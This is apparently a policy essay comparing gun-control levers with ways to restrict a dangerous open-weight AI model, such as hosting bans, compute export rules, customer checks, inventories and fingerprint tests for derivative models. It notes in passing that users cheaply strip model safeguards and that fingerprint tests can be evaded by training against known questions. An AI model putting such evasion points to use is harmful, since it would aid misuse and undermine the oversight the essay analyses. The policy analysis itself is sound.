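A large fall in total use can coincide with a small fall in serious misuse. Suppose a model has a million users, 100 of whom intend serious harm, and a rule stops 770,000 users, including only ten of those 100. The rule reduces the number of users by 77% but the number of dangerous users by 10%.

Gun programmes have a similar problem. Reuter and Mouzos summarise research which found that American city buybacks collected hardly any of the pistols that young offenders preferred, and that many of the surrendered guns took unusual or obsolete ammunition. A single remaining gun can also kill many people, as at Port Arthur.

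One skilled person can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and publish the result for people who could not have done so themselves, whereas one person with a gun does not make everyone else's gun more dangerous. Casper and colleagues report that users have already modified thousands of open-weight text models to remove their safeguards. They note that even when a developer trains a model to resist such changes, undoing the protection may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

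How much this matters depends on what the remaining users can do. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety. The 2026 attacks on South Korean financial institutions are more recent evidence of serious misuse, though they were far from catastrophic.

The most skilled attackers may also depend least on the banned model. If another open-weight model is nearly as good, they can switch to it, so surviving copies of the banned one add little danger. Less skilled offenders are more likely to need a website that runs the model for them, so a rule that closes such sites could stop some of these offenders. The case for restricting a released model is therefore stronger for harms that many unskilled people commit, such as making fake nude images, than for an attack that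 one expert could carry out with a saved copy.

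## Which levers carry over from firearms to model weights

Most levers governments have used on firearms, from dealer licences to prison sentences, have a counterpart for model weights. Those that act on businesses carry over best, because both guns and models are easier to control when users depend on a company to supply something. Buybacks carry over worst, because a person can hand in a file and keep another copy. None of these levers does much to restrain a foreign state or a skilled criminal group that already has the weights.

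### Dealers, hosting platforms and inference providers

Massachusetts cut recorded sales of banned rifles by about two thirds with a notice to gun dealers. For model weights, the nearest counterparts to dealers are hosting platforms and inference providers. A government can order both to drop a model at little public cost, because it mainly has to publish a list of restricted models, decide which derivatives count and check what the companies offer.

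Inference providers are probably a more useful target than Hugging Face, which people no longer need once they have saved the weights. A provider's customers need the provider for every request.

Gun dealers need a licence, which the state can revoke. Hosting platforms in the United States don't need one to distribute models, so the government would have to threaten them with a different penalty. According to Sharma, officials in 2026 considered an order that would have made American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

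Controls on platforms would not reach weights that people had already saved, just as controls on dealers did not reach rifles that people already owned. Model users can also switch to a foreign platform without leaving home, which most rifle buyers cannot do.

### Ammunition, chips and rented computing

A gun is of little use without ammunition, and New Zealand now requires owners to join its register when they buy ammunition. Registration has since risen sharply, though licence renewals and other triggers for registration also contributed. The counterpart for models is computing power. Rented computing is most like ammunition, because users pay by the hour and have to keep buying it. A chip is more like a gun part, which the owner buys once and can use for years.

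The U.S. Commerce Department decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over the internet, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in another country.

Since November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has required a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that the sender knows will supply significant computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. Exporters and data centres have to investigate who owns their customers. The bureau also says it will consider penalties, such as import restrictions, for countries that tolerate evasion.

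According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work among them. The rule also applies when a data centre starts serving these customers after receiving the chips.

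The rule could slow the training of future Chinese models, but it does little to restrict models already public. The eight or sixteen chips that can run Kimi K3 are far below the threshold, and an American or South Korean customer can rent any number of chips without triggering this licence requirement.

To restrict a released model, a government would need cloud companies to find out who their customers are and preferably what those customers are running. Banks already have to identify their customers to prevent money laundering, and several proposals would extend these "know your customer" checks to computing. The US government has started to do so with a January rule that made checks on remote users a condition of some chip export licences (Federal Register, 2026). Applicants must also list remote users with links to China, Russia and six other places.

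Chip makers can make similar demands. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report that Nvidia now requires smaller cloud companies to name their customers before it allocates chips. Nvidia has not published these requirements. It also has a commercial reason to ask, because demand for its chips exceeds supply.

A cloud company cannot tell from a customer's name which model the customer has loaded. To find out, it would have to inspect files or requests, which *Beyond Training* (2026) considers a greater threat to privacy than monitoring the training of new models. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) discusses automated checks on a selected group of customers but doubts that these checks would be legally and commercially viable on the scale required. Cloud companies could instead look for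 unusual patterns of computing use. This might expose someone searching a large amount of software for weaknesses, but only if lawful customers seldom use as much computing power.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes another proposal, in which cloud companies would count the hours each customer uses their chips and issue warnings as the customer approaches a threshold. The companies would not have to look at the customer's data or code. However, a weekend of running Kimi K3 uses fairly little rented computing, so a threshold low enough to catch it would also cover a great many lawful customers. A customer could also stay below the threshold by dividing the work among several companies.

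Cloud records do not cover privately owned machines. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), commercial GPUs have no trustworthy way to monitor how people use them. Chatham House notes in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that developers are also making models more efficient, so they run on a wider range of devices. Controls on computing are therefore most useful for the largest models, and only until cheaper hardware can run them.

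### Registers and inventories

Compliance was highest where the state already knew who had the guns. A register of everyone who has a copy of a model would be impractical, but a government can require organisations to keep an inventory of the models in their products and systems. The House Homeland Security Committee's recommendations on this subject are under the heading "Know What Is Running".

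Inventories mainly cover agencies, large companies and their suppliers. They should cost little if engineers record the base model when they download it, and much more if a company has to reconstruct that record years later.

An inventory fails if a supplier lies or does not know what it used. Companies may also fear that disclosure will lead to a ban, as many American gun owners feared registration would. A central list would also be a security risk, because an attacker could use it to find banks that run a model with a known flaw. Companies could instead keep their own inventories and disclose them to customers, and to regulators on request. This would expose less information but make it harder for a government to estimate how widely companies use a model.

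### Serial numbers and tests for derivative models

A serial number lets police link a gun to its recorded history. Model weights have no serial number that survives alteration, so investigators have to compare models, which is most reliable when they have the weights of both. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes statistical tests of whether two models began from the same random starting weights. The tests identified every related pair among 210 pairs of models drawn from 21 open-weight models. They can work even after extensive further training, and can show when only part of one model came from another.

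Often an inspector can only send questions to a model and read the answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) introduces a test that needs only this access. The inspector gives the suspect model and the possible parent the same random beginnings of text and counts how often both choose the same next token. Unrelated models sometimes agree by chance, so the inspector also compares the suspect with several control models. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any control, the inspector concludes that one derives from the other.

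Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, choose their questions more carefully. For each of about 300 questions, a program searches for wording that makes the original model slightly more likely to produce one chosen word than another. Derivatives tend to keep these slight differences, while unrelated models match them much less often. The team tested 693 altered versions of five models. The method worked better when the service revealed each word's probability than when it returned only text.

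| Test | What the inspector needs | Derivatives found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Independence Tests* | Both models' weights | All related pairs among 210 | Depend on the chosen threshold |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers only | 80–90% | 5–10% of models flagged |
| Hu and colleagues | Word probabilities | 88–97% | Up to 0.6% of unrelated models |
| Hu and colleagues | Answers only | 81–98% | Up to 1.5% of unrelated models |

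The false-alarm figures are not directly comparable, because Nikolić and colleagues report the share of flagged models that were flagged wrongly, which depends on how many real derivatives are in the sample. Even a low error rate can make many of the accusations false if few products contain the banned model. Suppose an agency tests 1,000 products, of which 50 contain it. At the worst rates Hu and colleagues report for tests based on answers alone, the agency would find about 41 of the 50 and wrongly flag 14 others. About a quarter of the accusations would be false, so a positive result should lead to a request for records or weights, not an immediate penalty.

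The tests take little enough time and money for routine use. Hu and colleagues needed about 60 hours on one GPU to prepare the questions for an eight-billion-parameter model, then 28 minutes to test each suspect model using only its answers. *KBF* (2026), a paper on auditing AI services, reports that collecting the data to check 12 models with an earlier method cost $29.78.

Deliberate evasion is a bigger problem than cost. Nikolić and colleagues assume that nobody is trying to defeat their test. Hu and colleagues defeated their own test by training the suspect model with full knowledge of the questions and word pairs. When they used only knowledge of the general method, the test still detected nearly all the derivatives. An authority would therefore have to keep its questions secret and replace them regularly. Their test also missed some heavily altered models, although these had often lost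 much of their general ability.

A mismatch can also have an innocent explanation. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies the model behind a paid service from its one-word answers. One service that claimed to offer Kimi K2.5 appeared to be running the older Kimi K2. But when the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning at other providers of K2.5, the three that gave usable answers also appeared to be running K2, so the test could not distinguish a substituted model from a changed setting. Another service, which claimed to offer Llama 4 Maverick, appeared to be running a different laboratory's model.

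Fingerprinting methods designed for text models are much less reliable on models that also process images, according to *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). Training a model on another model's answers, which the Senate's draft defence bill would count as derivation, is also difficult to prove. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) tests for this by comparing a suspect model with an older relative. It found signs that Alibaba's QwQ-32B had learned from DeepSeek-R1. For OpenAI's gpt-oss, the only available relative was the much older GPT-2 XL, which the paper considers unlikely to be a reliable reference.

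The UK AI Security Institute compares such methods to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, which is useful even though offenders can evade it. For now, the tests are good enough to find careless suppliers and to decide whom to investigate further, but not to certify that a product contains no restricted model.

### Buybacks and help with switching

Paying owners to surrender guns achieved much more than paying people to delete model weights could. Someone paid to delete a model could keep a backup, and could even make extra copies to claim more money.

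A government could instead pay for replacing the model, including retraining a substitute and checking that it performs well. This would mostly help small firms, public bodies and companies that have built a model into a larger system. As an illustration, paying 10,000 firms $20,000 each would cost $200 million before administrative costs.

Some of that money would go to firms that were about to change models anyway, since developers release new ones every few months. The programme could limit this by paying only for complicated replacements and asking for evidence that the new system is in use. It could also fund a good open-weight substitute. As with film piracy, a good lawful alternative should make the restriction work better, although a safer substitute would not attract someone who wants the dangerous capability.

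### Amnesties and grace periods

A later amnesty in New South Wales brought in many unregistered guns, but Canada's repeated extensions of its amnesty gave owners a reason to wait. Companies that use a restricted model also need time to replace it, but a long warning before downloads stop would let anyone save a copy.

A government could reduce this problem by setting two dates. Hosting platforms would have to remove the model on the day of the announcement, while companies already using it would have a fixed period, perhaps six months, to switch. The chip rule similarly took effect on publication but gave data centres already above the threshold until February 17, 2027 to obtain a licence. People with early warning could still save copies of a model, and foreign sites would remain open.

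Companies also need a safe way to report banned models they discover after the deadline. A firm that found a renamed model in a supplier's product a year later would have a reason to say nothing if reporting it meant certain punishment. In Australia, owners of illegal guns had a similar reason not to report thefts. Protecting firms that report promptly and remove the model would have little downside, although a dishonest firm could abuse the protection by claiming to have just discovered a violation it already knew about.

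### Penalties for possession and harmful use

New York rarely charged anyone with keeping an unregistered assault weapon, and a ban on possessing model weights would be at least as hard to enforce in people's homes. Such a ban would mainly influence organisations with lawyers, auditors and employees who might report them. It would also give police another charge to bring after seizing a computer for some other reason.

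Such a ban could punish people who had forgotten an old download, and hinder researchers who study the model. Even a model with dangerous cyber capability can have defensive uses, as Hugging Face's use of a Zhipu model showed. Britain's offence avoids much of this problem because models made to produce child abuse images have hardly any lawful use. A ban on a general cyber model would need exceptions for security work, and criminals could claim to be doing that work.

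The state can punish harmful use without finding every copy of a model. Fraud and unauthorised access to computers are already crimes in many countries, whichever model the offender used. These laws place little burden on lawful users, but investigations are slow, and offenders may be anonymous or abroad. If a higher sentence depended on using a banned model, prosecutors would also have to prove that the offender used one in the attack.

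For a catastrophe such as a pandemic, prevention would also matter far more than prosecution afterwards. MacCarthy describes a test in which a researcher told an altered Chinese model that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus. The model answered, although this does not prove that the instructions would have worked.

### A model with dangerous cyber capability

Suppose a foreign developer publishes Model X, which has several hundred billion parameters. Three months later, government testers find that it can build complete cyberattack tools on its own. Zhipu's newest model is a similar case. The House Homeland Security Committee says NIST identified it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

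The government orders domestic platforms and inference providers to stop offering Model X immediately. Companies have six months to remove it from their products and can get help switching. Cloud companies must identify customers who rent enough computing power to run it. Keeping a copy remains legal, but passing it on becomes an offence.

A large bank runs a derivative of Model X on its own servers to answer customers' questions. The model should appear in the bank's inventory or its supplier's records, and the bank's lawyers will want it removed before the deadline. The bank can afford to test a replacement, so it will probably comply unless the records are wrong.

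If a small accounting firm uses Model X through an inference provider and the provider withdraws it, the firm has to choose another model, which may take an afternoon. If Model X is hidden inside software the firm bought, the firm depends on the software company to replace it.

A hobbyist saved the weights in the first week but has no machine that can run them. The cloud company now asks for identification, so the hobbyist may decide that an experiment is not worth the trouble. The file will probably stay on a drive and do no harm. The ban on passing on copies is meant for a more serious case, in which a hobbyist removes the safeguards and publishes the result.

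A criminal group that saved the weights can rent computing power abroad, use a stolen identity or buy its own machine. Customer checks may delay it and leave evidence for investigators, but they are unlikely to stop a well-funded group.

A foreign state can run Model X in its own data centres, where domestic possession laws and inventories do not apply. Chip controls may limit how many copies the state can run at once, but not its access to the weights.

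| User | Most useful levers | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Large company | Inventory, deadline, contracts | Removes the model within months |
| Small firm | Rule on inference providers, help with switching | Switches quickly if it knows about the model |
| Hobbyist | Customer checks, penalty for passing on copies | Keeps the file but may stop using it |
| Criminal group | Customer checks, penalties for harmful use | Some delay and a higher chance of being caught |
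| Foreign state | Chip controls, diplomacy | Little change |

These outcomes are judgements, since no government has tried this combination. If they are roughly right, lawful use would fall sharply while the most capable attackers kept the model. The restriction could still prevent accidents at companies and attacks by people who cannot run Model X themselves. Whether that justifies the restriction depends on how much of the danger comes from those groups.

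### Objections to the controls

One objection is that restrictions push use out of sight. Companies might hide their models, and enthusiasts might move from Hugging Face to private groups where nobody counts downloads or reports dangerous versions. MacCarthy welcomes part of this effect, because ordinary businesses avoid underground markets. The objection is more serious for hobbyists, who have less to lose. A government can reduce the problem by restricting distribution and commercial use without criminalizing every old copy, and by protecting companies that report a hidden model. The House committees also found that much current use is already hard to track, so there is less visibility to lose.

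The burden on lawful users is more certain than the benefit. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to verify users' identities, which would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse. That is a strong argument against checking every download. Checks on large rentals of computing power would affect fewer people but miss small models and privately owned machines. A ban limited to models that have failed a safety assessment would spare many more users than a ban on every model from one country.

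Restrictions could also help closed developers by removing cheap competitors. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other signatories opposed broad limits on open-weight models in a letter that Sharma describes. Some of them have a commercial interest in open models, but their concern is reasonable. If the government restricted all Chinese models now, many companies would have to pay more or accept worse results. Restricting one dangerous model would affect competition much less, if the government applied the same safety tests to closed models and let safer open-weight models replace it.

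### International agreement and preparation

A domestic rule would work better if other countries' platforms and cloud companies followed it too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that governments or an international body require large cloud companies to identify customers above a set threshold and refuse access to those they cannot verify. Inspectors would check the companies' records. This would make it harder for users to avoid the rule by switching to a provider in another country, but it would require participation from countries that profit from renting out computing power or want to use it themselves.

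MacCarthy considers narrow cooperation between the United States and China feasible on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. He notes that the two countries already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centres, and that they planned to begin talks on AI safety in September 2026. An agreement could get a dangerous model removed from ModelScope as well as Hugging Face. It would be more valuable if it applied before publication, when a developer can still keep the weights private. China may restrict some releases for its own reasons, since the House Homeland Security Committee reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

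States that want to use a model for espionage have little reason to honour such an agreement, and criminals are not parties to it. Governments therefore also need to make attacks less likely to succeed. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that policymakers overestimate the long-term importance of chip controls and pay too little attention to cloud services, identity systems, monitoring and security tools. Preparing for a model like Model X would mean finding and fixing weaknesses in important software and helping banks and hospitals detect intrusions. This protects them whichever model an attacker uses, although small organisations may take years to install fixes.

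Restrictions and preparation can support each other. Another Just Security article argues that export controls may gain time but cannot determine who leads in AI once open-weight models have spread. The delay helps if defenders use it to prepare. About five months separated Mythos Preview from Zhipu's comparable model, and software companies could have used that time to prepare for an open-weight model with similar abilities, without anyone having to give up a copy.
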